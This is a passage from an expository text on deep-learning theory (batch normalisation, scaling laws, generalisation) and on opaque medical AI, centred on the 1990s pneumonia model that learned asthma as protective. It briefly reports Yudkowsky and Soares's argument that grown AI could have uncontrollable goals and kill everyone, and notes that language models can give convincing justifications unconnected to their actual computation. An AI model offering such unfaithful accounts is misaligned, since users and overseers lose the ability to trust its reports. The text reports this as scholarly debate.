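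The paper's best-known claim, that the network needed 14 times fewer steps, comes from the third row, where several other settings changed too. In the second row, batch normalisation by itself more than halved the number of steps. Ioffe and Szegedy could therefore identify its separate effect, whereas Captain Cook could not tell which of his measures prevented scurvy. Batch normalisation also made the higher learning rates possible. At five times the usual rate, the original network's weights grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

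Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit of batch normalisation to a reduction in *internal covariate shift*. Each layer of a network takes its inputs from the layer before, so when training changes the early layers, the distribution of inputs to the later ones changes too, and they have to readjust. Normalising the inputs should keep their distribution steadier. As evidence, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to read handwritten digits with and without batch normalisation. With it, the inputs to a typical unit drifted much less and the network learned faster. But the experiment could not rule out that batch normalisation sped up learning for some reason other than steadying the inputs.

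### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a prize at the field's main conference for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had partly worked, since alchemists contributed to metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but added that they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for health care.

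Batch normalisation was one of Rahimi's examples. Everyone said that it worked by reducing internal covariate shift. Rahimi wanted to know why reducing the shift would speed up training, what evidence there was that the method reduced it, and what internal covariate shift was.

Yann LeCun, who had founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, replied online that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is valuable, but said that invention is too, and that it has usually come first. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because it had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite ample evidence that they worked.

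LeCun's history is a good argument against making engineers wait for a theory, but Rahimi had not asked them to wait. He had said in the speech that it is acceptable to use methods one does not understand. He objected that researchers kept repeating an explanation of batch normalisation that they had barely tested.

### Testing the explanation

Santurkar, Tsipras and two colleagues at MIT tested whether batch normalisation helps training by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), they trained three versions of an image-recognition network: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added straight after it. The noise's mean and variance changed at every training step, restoring the instability that batch normalisation supposedly removes. The noisy version's layer inputs were less stable than those of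 the network without batch normalisation, yet it trained almost as well as the normal batch-normalised version and much better than the plain one. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from learning at all.

The mean and variance may have been the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a definition closer to the original idea. They compared each layer's gradient before and after the program updated all the earlier layers. If internal covariate shift is the problem, batch normalisation should make the two gradients more alike, but it often made them less alike. In a simplified 25-layer network, there was almost no shift during training without batch normalisation. With it, there was a great deal of shift, yet the network learned far better.

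These experiments apply Woodward's test by changing the supposed cause to see whether the effect changes too. They are strong evidence against the original explanation, though a defender could still look for another definition of the shift.

The MIT group proposed instead that batch normalisation smooths the *loss landscape*, a surface whose height is the loss and whose horizontal directions are the weights. On a rugged surface, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the slope a short distance away, so a large step may increase the loss. Santurkar and colleagues found that, early in training, the gradient changed almost a hundred times less along the direction of each step with batch normalisation. That would explain why higher learning rates become safe. Other ways of normalising also smoothed the surface and worked about as well, although they made the input distributions less stable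 than in a network without normalisation.

The paper supported this account with theorems, one of which is false. That theorem states that if the starting weights point in roughly the right direction, batch normalisation always puts them at least as close to a good solution as they would be without it. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refute it with a single unit and three data points. They start the unit at weights 1 and 3, which are already optimal without batch normalisation. The theorem implies that these weights must also be optimal with it, but they are not, because the gradient there is not zero. The counterexample does not affect the theorems about smoothness. It also does not prove the claim in their title, because a theorem that fails in one case may hold in most others.

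Smoothing is still the usual alternative to the original explanation of batch normalisation, and *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) includes it in a summary of current views. Few people consider the question settled. *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) calls a full theoretical understanding of the method's stabilising effect an open question, and Dannemann and Junike write that nobody fully understands how the method works.

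Meanwhile, engineers have found that they may not need normalisation. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, generally use a relative of batch normalisation that averages over the units for one example instead of over a mini-batch. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced it with the function tanh(αx), which calculates no mean or variance. The function leaves small values nearly proportional and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. Their transformers did as well as ordinary ones or better, mostly without retuning. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a similar S-shaped function that did better still, and attributes the stability of such networks to the limit on extreme values. That part of what normalisation does may have been enough. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*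 (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers removed the normalisation layers from a finished language model, GPT-2, and retrained it briefly to compensate.

### Scaling laws

Some of the most useful knowledge about training consists of formulas that nobody has derived from a theory. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and its loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

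L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, presumably because no one can predict every next word.

DeepMind's largest language model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about as much computation, but the formula gives it a loss of 1.94, which means it should typically give the correct token a probability of about 14.4 per cent instead of 13.6. DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. OpenAI later reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

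None of this explains why the loss follows such a curve. Doubling the number of weights shrinks the second term by about 21 per cent, because α is 0.34, but the fit doesn't explain why α is 0.34. The measured values are also uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed DeepMind's data in 2024 and put β at about 0.37. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists candidate explanations based on the structure of the data, and adds that the exponents may also depend on the network's design and the training method. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic cases.

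With a scaling law, researchers can answer some what-if questions about the effect of more weights or more text without knowing the mechanism. The law summarizes empirical results and is reliable only for similar networks trained on similar data. It also predicts an average loss, so a figure of 1.94 does not show whether a model can translate a contract or add two numbers.

### Why networks do well on new examples

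Before deep learning, theorists already had proofs about when success on training examples carries over to new ones. In a simple version, a learner chooses one rule from a fixed list of H rules after seeing n randomly drawn examples. With 95 per cent probability, the rule's error rate on the training examples differs from its true error rate by no more than

√((ln H + ln 40)/2n).

For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, that is 2.3 percentage points. The guarantee weakens as the list of rules grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain a rule that fits the examples by luck.

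The theorem holds for neural networks too, but it guarantees nothing useful about them. One of the networks in the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues had about 1.65 million weights. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, the list of possible networks has 2 to the power of about 53 million entries. With 50,000 training photographs, the formula allows a gap of about 19, but two error rates cannot differ by more than 1.

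Training may never reach most of the networks on that enormous list, which would make the effective list much shorter. The experiment tested this. After memorising the random labels, the network scored about 10 per cent on new photographs, the same as guessing among ten categories. When trained on the real labels, without the usual precautions against memorising, it scored about 86 per cent. The list of possible networks and the training error were the same both times, so a theory that considers only those two things cannot explain why one network generalised and the other did not.

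The explanation has to involve the data and the training process. Researchers have worked out part of it for simplified networks whose layers only multiply and add. According to Simon and colleagues, these networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before complicated ones. A network trained on real photographs could then fit most of them using patterns that recur in new photographs. Random labels have no such patterns, so the network can only memorise them.

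Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, argued in 2025 that the puzzle is less deep than people say. Some older theorems replace the length of the list with the length of the shortest description of the rule the learner chose. They give a meaningful guarantee for a trained network that compresses well, however many weights it has. This explains why a compressible network generalises, but not why training so often finds compressible networks.

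### Is some of the opacity irreducible?

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, the philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish not understanding a network's predictions from not understanding how it learned. They call the second *learning opacity* and attribute it to three features that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather or an ecosystem. Lack of access to the training process is not the cause, since engineers can record every weight at every step and still not understand it.

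The first is sensitivity to starting conditions. They illustrate this with a formula from population biology, in which each generation's size is 4x(1 − x), where x is the size of the previous one. Starting from 0.51, the tenth generation is about 0.53; starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. Forecasters cannot measure the weather exactly enough to escape this problem. Engineers know their starting weights exactly but cannot anticipate the effect of a choice. Training programs draw the starting weights at random, and a modest change in the range they draw from can shift the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points, or determine whether a network learns at all.

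Training also involves feedback. Each weight's next step depends on the gradient, which depends on all the weights, so every step changes the gradient. This makes it very hard to find a formula for the path the weights will follow. Researchers instead run experiments and generalise from them, which carries the usual risks of statistical work. They may favour experiments that show their own method at its best, or rely on concepts they have not defined properly. Internal covariate shift is a good example of such a concept, though not one that Stein and Raidl give.

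Finally, learning depends on the data, including details that nobody would notice. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a change too small to see in a single training image altered a network's answers for 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples also matters. A network classified shapes better when its training began with squares, circles and equilateral triangles and later moved on to more varied shapes.

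Removing any of these features would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. They suspect that trying to reduce it "might be a pipe dream" unless developers build interpretable systems from the start.

Recent work on the *edge of stability* is the best reason to doubt the stronger version of this conclusion. If the loss is ½sw², where w is a weight and s measures how sharply the loss curves, then the gradient is sw, and each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. When η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so the weight crosses the minimum but ends up half as far from it. When s is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and the weight overshoots further every time. The weight moves away from the minimum whenever s exceeds 2/η, which is 20 in this case.

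In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when the program uses all the examples at every step, the curvature in typical networks rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. One would expect training either to stay well below that limit or to break down. Later work largely explained why it does neither. Overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter parts of the landscape, which lowers the curvature and reduces the overshooting. The curvature then starts to rise again.

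*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen and colleagues, 2024) goes further and derives an equation, the *central flow*, for the smooth path that remains once the oscillations average out. The equation accurately predicts the long-run path of real networks, but it has serious limits. Computing it is feasible only for small networks and datasets, it loses accuracy at high learning rates, and it may fail for networks that use the common function max(0, x). Still, the edge of stability is a feedback process and the equation describes it well, so feedback alone does not put the dynamics of training beyond theory.

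Theory has also begun to make training cheaper. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so engineers would otherwise have to search for it again at full size. Theorists studied what happens as the width becomes infinite and worked out how to rescale the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly constant. Engineers can now tune a small network and transfer the settings to a large one. The theory does not fully explain why this works at the widths people use.

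Simon and colleagues take such results as signs of a future science of "learning mechanics". They hope to describe training through the loss, the curvature and other averages without predicting every weight, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following each molecule. Sensitivity to small changes matters less at that level, and networks with different random starting weights often end up with similar internal representations. Stein and Raidl also recommend looking for the right level of detail, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. But the proposal is still mostly a forecast. Simon and colleagues concede that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science", more than eight years after Rahimi's speech.

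We could have a complete theory of learning and still not know what a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to work at too low a level to answer questions about meaning, which they leave to mechanistic interpretability.

### "Grown, not crafted" and intellectual debt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers understand the training program because they wrote it. But the program sets the weights, and nobody chose what those weights do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare engineers to biologists who can read every letter of a person's DNA but cannot tell from it how that person will behave. They infer that developers cannot reliably give a powerful AI the goals they want, a step in their argument that building a superhuman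 AI with present methods would kill everyone.

The phrase describes fairly well how networks come about, but it understates how much people decide. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, points out that scientists who use machine learning bring theory in when they pose the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Growers can also control much of what they grow without understanding how it works, as farmers did when they bred wheat before anyone knew about genes. But farmers could discard a bad crop and try again, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody will get a second attempt with a superhuman AI. Their conclusion depends more on that claim than on the metaphor.

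Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, is concerned with more ordinary systems. In 2019 he used the term *intellectual debt* for what people take on when they use an answer before they can explain it. Medicine has long done this, but Zittrain worries that machine learning will create many more such debts and that unexplained systems will start to interact. He recalls a used biology book that Amazon listed in 2011 for about $1.7 million. One seller's software priced the book just below a rival's copy, while the rival's software priced its copy about 27 per cent above the first seller's. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by roughly a quarter in every round.

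LeCun objects that technology normally precedes theory, and Simon and colleagues make the same point with steam engines and aeroplanes. On this view, it is not unusual for a technology to work before anyone can explain it, and using it often helps people find the explanation. History supports this, though the explanation can take a long time. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. History is less reassuring about the years in between, when users have only a track record to go on and may not notice that conditions have changed, as with the switch from lemons to limes. Zittrain wants people to keep track of where they rely on unexplained answers, not to stop using them. That is hard to do when, as with batch normalisation, most users believe that somebody has already supplied the explanation.

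## A pneumonia model and the dispute over unexplained medical AI

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several computer models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler model. People on both sides of the debate about medical AI now cite the case, because the fault that worried the researchers would not have shown up in an ordinary accuracy test.

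### Predicting who would die

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, wanted to help doctors decide which patients they could safely treat at home. Home treatment costs less than a hospital stay and is usually more comfortable. The researchers used the records of 14,199 adults whom 78 hospitals had treated for pneumonia in the late 1980s, about 11 per cent of whom died. Clinical experts picked 46 variables that might affect the risk of death, including age, breathing rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

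They compared eight models. One was a neural network with about 600 weights, and another was a set of if–then rules. A third was logistic regression, a standard method in medicine that adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. For each model, fewer than 1.5 per cent of the test patients it ranked among the safest 30 per cent had died. Across the range the researchers examined, the models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

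The networks have a clearer advantage on another measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that the AUC of neural networks had been about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression on these patients, and 0.86 compared with 0.77 on a different set of pneumonia records.

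### The asthma rule

On one of the datasets, the rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but Caruana and colleagues explain that the rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. None of the 46 variables recorded treatment, so no model could separate the effect of asthma from that of intensive care.

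The researchers assumed that the neural networks, which were trained on the same records, had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they were more worried about patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received especially prompt care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers could read the whole list of rules in the rule-based model and delete a bad one. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight. They therefore chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

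This account comes from a 2015 study. The 1997 paper does not mention the asthma rule, although it notes that people find it hard to inspect a trained network or to add medical expertise missing from the data. Rich Caruana worked on both studies.

For the later study, Caruana and colleagues trained a more transparent model on the 14,199 patients. It calculates a risk score

β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

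where β₀ is a starting value and each fⱼ is a curve that shows how many points one variable adds or takes away. The last sum covers a few pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, whose effects depend on each other. A score s corresponds to a probability of death of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of −2.2 means about 10 per cent, and one extra point, roughly what a fever above 41.5°C adds, raises this to 23 per cent.

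The new model had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, the new model was also as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. Its graph for asthma showed the same false protection, as did its graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients in the last two groups had also received earlier or more intensive care, and recommended checking this before changing the model.

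An expert can repair the asthma fault by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Retraining the model without the asthma variable would be less safe, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related variables such as wheezing.

Reading the model gave the researchers procedural knowledge of how each variable changed the score, but they also needed some medical knowledge to recognise the asthma graph as a fault. They knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that intensive care saves lives. Someone without that knowledge could have looked at the same graph and concluded that asthma protects people. Caruana and colleagues stress that the model is not causal and that experts have to work out the reasons behind its patterns.

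### Why the test set could not reveal the fault

The asthma patients in the test set had been treated in the same hospitals as those in the training set, received the same intensive care and mostly survived. A model that rated them as low-risk was therefore right, and a corrected model would have scored worse.

Suppose that 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 in 100 would die at home. The test set reflects only the first figure, so a model that predicts 5 per cent looks perfectly accurate. If doctors use it to send asthma patients home, 15 more in every 100 die. Records from other hospitals would not expose the mistake if those hospitals also gave asthma patients intensive care.

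The models predicted the risk of death under the usual treatment, but doctors needed to know the risk at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They could not check this because their data covered only people in hospital. The assumption fails for anyone whose risk is low because of hospital care. This is an unusual case of distribution shift because doctors would cause it by following the model's advice, even if the patients stayed the same.

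Cooper and colleagues suggested testing the model by randomising doctors. Some would have access to the model's predictions and others would not, and researchers would compare deaths, serious complications and the number of patients treated at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be ideal, but it would be unethical because some severely ill people would go home. Unlike an evaluation on a test set, a trial that randomised doctors would measure what happens when they use the model.

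A trial could still miss the asthma fault. Sensible doctors might ignore the model's advice about patients with asthma, and an improvement for most patients can hide harm to a few. If the model prevented ten deaths but caused three among people with asthma, the overall result would be seven fewer deaths. Investigators would see the three deaths only if they looked at asthma patients separately, and they would need a reason to do so.

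### Underspecification

Training can also produce many different models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently in use. Alexander D'Amour and a large group of colleagues, mostly at Google, named this problem *underspecification* in 2020. In one experiment, they trained several networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs. Their scores varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data, so a hospital could not have relied on the ordinary scores to choose a network.

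The pneumonia study contains a milder example. Cooper and colleagues checked whether five of their models made the same mistakes. When each model picked out the 30 per cent of patients it rated safest, 31 of the patients picked by at least one model had died. Twelve of these deaths were missed by just one model, and only one was missed by all five. The models had nearly equal error rates, but the choice of model would have determined which patients were put at risk. These models differed in design and sometimes in the variables they used, so they had more reason to disagree than D'Amour's networks did.

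Developers can look for underspecification by training several models and checking where their predictions differ. This check would not have exposed the asthma fault, because the rules, the logistic regression and the later transparent model had all learned it.

### London's argument and computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alex John London defended the use of opaque systems in medicine in 2019. His argument runs roughly as follows:

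1. Doctors have a duty to prevent harm to their patients.
2. A less accurate system does harm, because it leaves some diseases undiagnosed and sends other patients for needless tests.
3. Medicine has long accepted effective treatments whose mechanism nobody knew, so doctors do not generally need an explanation before they use something.
4. Therefore, where the underlying causes are poorly understood, doctors should prefer an accurate opaque system to a less accurate one that they can explain.

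In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) quotes London's conclusion that putting explainability first is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking".

Lemon juice and aspirin support the third premise, and the arrhythmia trial of the 1980s warns against trusting a treatment because its explanation sounds good. But the comparison with drugs supports a narrower conclusion than London's. A modern drug is normally tested in a trial in which some patients take it and others do not, whereas the pneumonia network was tested by comparing its predictions with old records. If doctors should treat opaque systems as they treat unexplained drugs, they should use the ones that have passed trials, and a good test score is not enough. The second premise has the same weakness, since the networks' greater accuracy was measured on patients who had already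 received hospital care.

In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offered a theory of knowledge to go with this position. Their *computational reliabilism* extends the reliabilist view of justified belief to computers. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a doctor who doesn't know how a reliable AI system arrived at a chemotherapy dose can still be justified in trusting its recommendation.

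Durán counts formal methods, expert competence and the practices of the research community as indicators of reliability, as well as test scores. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test, but experts know that the shape of a face does not predict criminality, so the system would not qualify as reliable.

Expert knowledge rules out that system because its input is absurd. The pneumonia network would have been harder to reject, because experts had chosen its variables and asthma is a sensible one to include. Only the direction of asthma's effect was wrong, and nobody could see the direction by looking at the network.

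### Reliable for whom?

A process is reliable only for some population and under some conditions. The pneumonia network was reliable at predicting deaths among adults who received the usual care in American hospitals in the late 1980s, but probably not at predicting whether people with asthma would survive at home. Both descriptions fit the same network, so a doctor who knows only that it is "a reliable process" does not know whether to believe its prediction about a particular patient. Epistemologists call this the *generality problem* and were arguing over it long before it came up for AI.

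Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a test score is a good estimate of a model's performance in use if the test set is large enough and the cases in use follow the same probability distribution as the test cases. This is true whether or not anybody can explain the model. They warn that the distribution can shift, and that some models do well in training only because they rely on misleading information in the data.

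Reliabilists can reply that they only ever meant reliability under particular conditions, which users should state and check. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, develop this reply for the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many very different images fit them. Astronomers are also falling behind with the analysis, which makes fast machine-learning methods attractive. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers should trust an opaque method only where other methods independently check its results, and that with such checks there is little need to explain the method.

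This is a good rule, and parts of medicine satisfy it. A biopsy, for instance, is an independent check on a system that looks for cancer in an image. The pneumonia researchers had no such check because their data contained no comparable patients treated at home.

Some writers whom Huang and Grote cite would rely on better data preparation and on software that detects unusual inputs, because they consider these more efficient than explanations. Such software would help with a new type of camera, but it would not have flagged an asthma patient, who would look just like the asthma patients in the training data. The doctor's planned use of the prediction was what made the case different. Even if reliabilism is correct about when a belief is justified, doctors still have to find out under what conditions a system is reliable, which in the pneumonia case took knowledge of causes.

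### Interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She denied that doctors usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. In her view, when the data consist of meaningful variables, developers who put in the effort can generally find a simple model that is as accurate as a complicated one. She also argued that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched it would make the black box unnecessary.

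The pneumonia data support Rudin on the first point, since the transparent model had the highest AUC of the models Caruana and colleagues compared. The studies Buijsman surveys also show no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. These findings weaken London's argument wherever a transparent model does as well as an opaque one, because the harm in his second premise then does not occur.

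Caruana (2017) took an even firmer position in a lecture. He said that a hypothetical model trained on data from a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first.

That requirement is hard to meet when a model is large. Caruana and colleagues also used their method to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 variables each, and it was about as accurate as the best opaque method. But the model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read through, so they sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's score. For a patient with a 93 per cent predicted risk, the largest contributions came from the number of previous hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. This explains the prediction well, but a doctor who reads six terms for one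 patient could easily miss a fault that affects another.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, support interpretable models where developers can build them, but point out that this is difficult for images and text. A doctor can understand a variable called asthma in a pneumonia record, but a mammogram has millions of pixels, and the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

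### Explanations after the fact

When developers cannot make a model interpretable, they often add a second program to explain its outputs. The most common type uses *feature attribution*, which assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of one case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports the formula's weights as the explanation. The formula holds only near that case. If a model's output is x², the line that fits best near x = 1 has a slope of 2, and the line that fits best near x = 3 has a slope of 6. Babic and colleagues object that two people denied a loan by the same model can therefore receive different explanations, neither of which describes how the model works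 in general.

SHAP, from 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a shared gain or cost. Babic and colleagues use the example of Alice and Bob sharing a ride. If Alice books, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books, it costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Each person's share is the average of their costs in the two cases, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob.

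For a medical model, the variables take the place of the passengers. In a made-up example, a patient has asthma and a high fever, and the model starts from an average risk of 10 per cent. Taking asthma into account first lowers the prediction to 6 per cent, and adding the fever then raises it to 16. In the other order, the fever raises it to 24 and asthma then lowers it to 16. SHAP assigns asthma the average of −4 and −8, which is −6 points, and the fever the average of +10 and +14, which is +12. Adding these shares to the average risk gives the model's prediction: 10 − 6 + 12 = 16.

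Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that doctors should not rely on explanations like these to judge individual decisions. Their main example was the heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the output. A heat map may highlight one area of a lung without showing what about that area mattered, and doctors tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, which again raises the problem of what the validation covers.

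Attribution would still have been useful to the pneumonia researchers. If SHAP had existed in the 1990s, applying it to a few asthma patients would probably have shown asthma lowering the network's predictions, and a doctor would have seen that something was wrong. This is a good reason to use such tools to find faults, but it does not make them a good basis for believing a prediction.

The asthma example also shows that an accurate explanation of a model is not by itself evidence about the world. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" would have been a true statement about the network, but "asthma protects people with pneumonia" is false. Oh and Jin (2026) make the general point in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Researchers establish that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and that an explanation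 is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison examines what causes the outcomes, so even a more reliable model or a more faithful explanation would not show that the model reaches its answers in the way that the world produces the outcomes.

Oh and Jin apply this even to an account of the computations inside a network, which would be more detailed but still about the network. They do allow explanations to suggest hypotheses, provided that researchers bring in outside evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment. In the pneumonia case, that evidence was doctors' knowledge of intensive care, which overturned the most obvious hypothesis.

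### Are people any easier to explain?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI often apply a double standard. People accept decisions from doctors and judges, even though nobody can inspect their brains and the reasons people give for their decisions are often inaccurate. If such reasons are good enough from a doctor, it is unfair to demand a complete account of the computation from a machine.

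Psychology supports the premise about people. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the geneticist Simon Myers point out that people regularly make up plausible reasons for their choices afterwards, without meaning to deceive, because they have no access to the mental processes behind them. In their view, people get along anyway because they test each other's reasons. They ask what someone would do if the facts were different, and notice when an answer contradicts an earlier one. Chater and Myers suggest questioning AI systems in the same way.

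They also admit the comparison has limits. People share a body, an evolutionary history and a similar kind of mind, so a listener has some grounds for thinking the reasons a speaker gives reflect the real ones. A language model can produce a convincing justification that has no reliable connection to the computation behind its answer. It could also pass every test in conversation and still be unreliable.

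The double-standard argument succeeds against anyone who wants a machine to account for every step. It works less well against the pneumonia researchers, who only wanted to be able to find out whether a model treated a dangerous condition as a safe one. Doctors can usually learn that about a colleague by asking. A model's mistake can also affect more patients. A doctor with a wrong idea about asthma harms her own patients, and her colleagues may notice, but a model gives the same bad advice in every hospital that uses it.

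### Justifiability

Babic and colleagues propose to replace the demand for explanation with a demand for justification. They distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that counts in favour of the act. Programs such as LIME are meant to give the first kind of reason, but they give at most the second. They conclude that people should openly ask for good reasons. On their account, an AI system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. People can trust a system that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

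They compare this to an appeal court, which checks whether a judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover her private motives. They also show that understanding a system can lower trust in it. For example, a simple, transparent program might allocate donated organs fairly, except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept this program, because everyone can see that it uses an unfair rule.

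Other authors use the word differently. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanation from justification by purpose: an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons intended to make the decision acceptable to the person it affects.

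The choice of definition matters in the pneumonia case. Under Babic and colleagues' definition, the hospitals could have offered an attractive justification: fewer unnecessary admissions, lower costs and no increase in deaths. This justification would have been wrong because it left out the expected harm to people with asthma, which nobody knew about. The reliability requirement is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but it has the same difficulty with populations and conditions as before. Muralidharan and Savulescu's definition is more demanding, because someone would have to say why it was correct to send a particular asthma patient home. The only available answer would be that such patients rarely die, and a doctor could point out that they survive because they go to intensive care.

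### Doctors and AI systems together

Doctors seldom let an AI system decide alone, so its accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decision. Buijsman collects experiments in which the two differed. In one, people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews and then saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time. People were right in 55.5 per cent of cases without the system and 53.9 per cent with it, largely because they usually kept their own answer when it disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those helped by a system with 85 per cent accuracy did worse than those helped by one with 75 per cent accuracy, apparently because they put in less effort.

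Buijsman takes this as an argument for explainability that London should accept, since London cares about outcomes. The experiments show that an accurate system may fail to improve decisions, but not that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman grants that current explanations usually fall short. He proposes giving AI a supporting role in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output.

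A randomised trial can measure the combined result. The largest trial of an opaque medical system so far is probably the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which enrolled about 106,000 women from April 2021 to December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or medium scores, two read those with the highest scores, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

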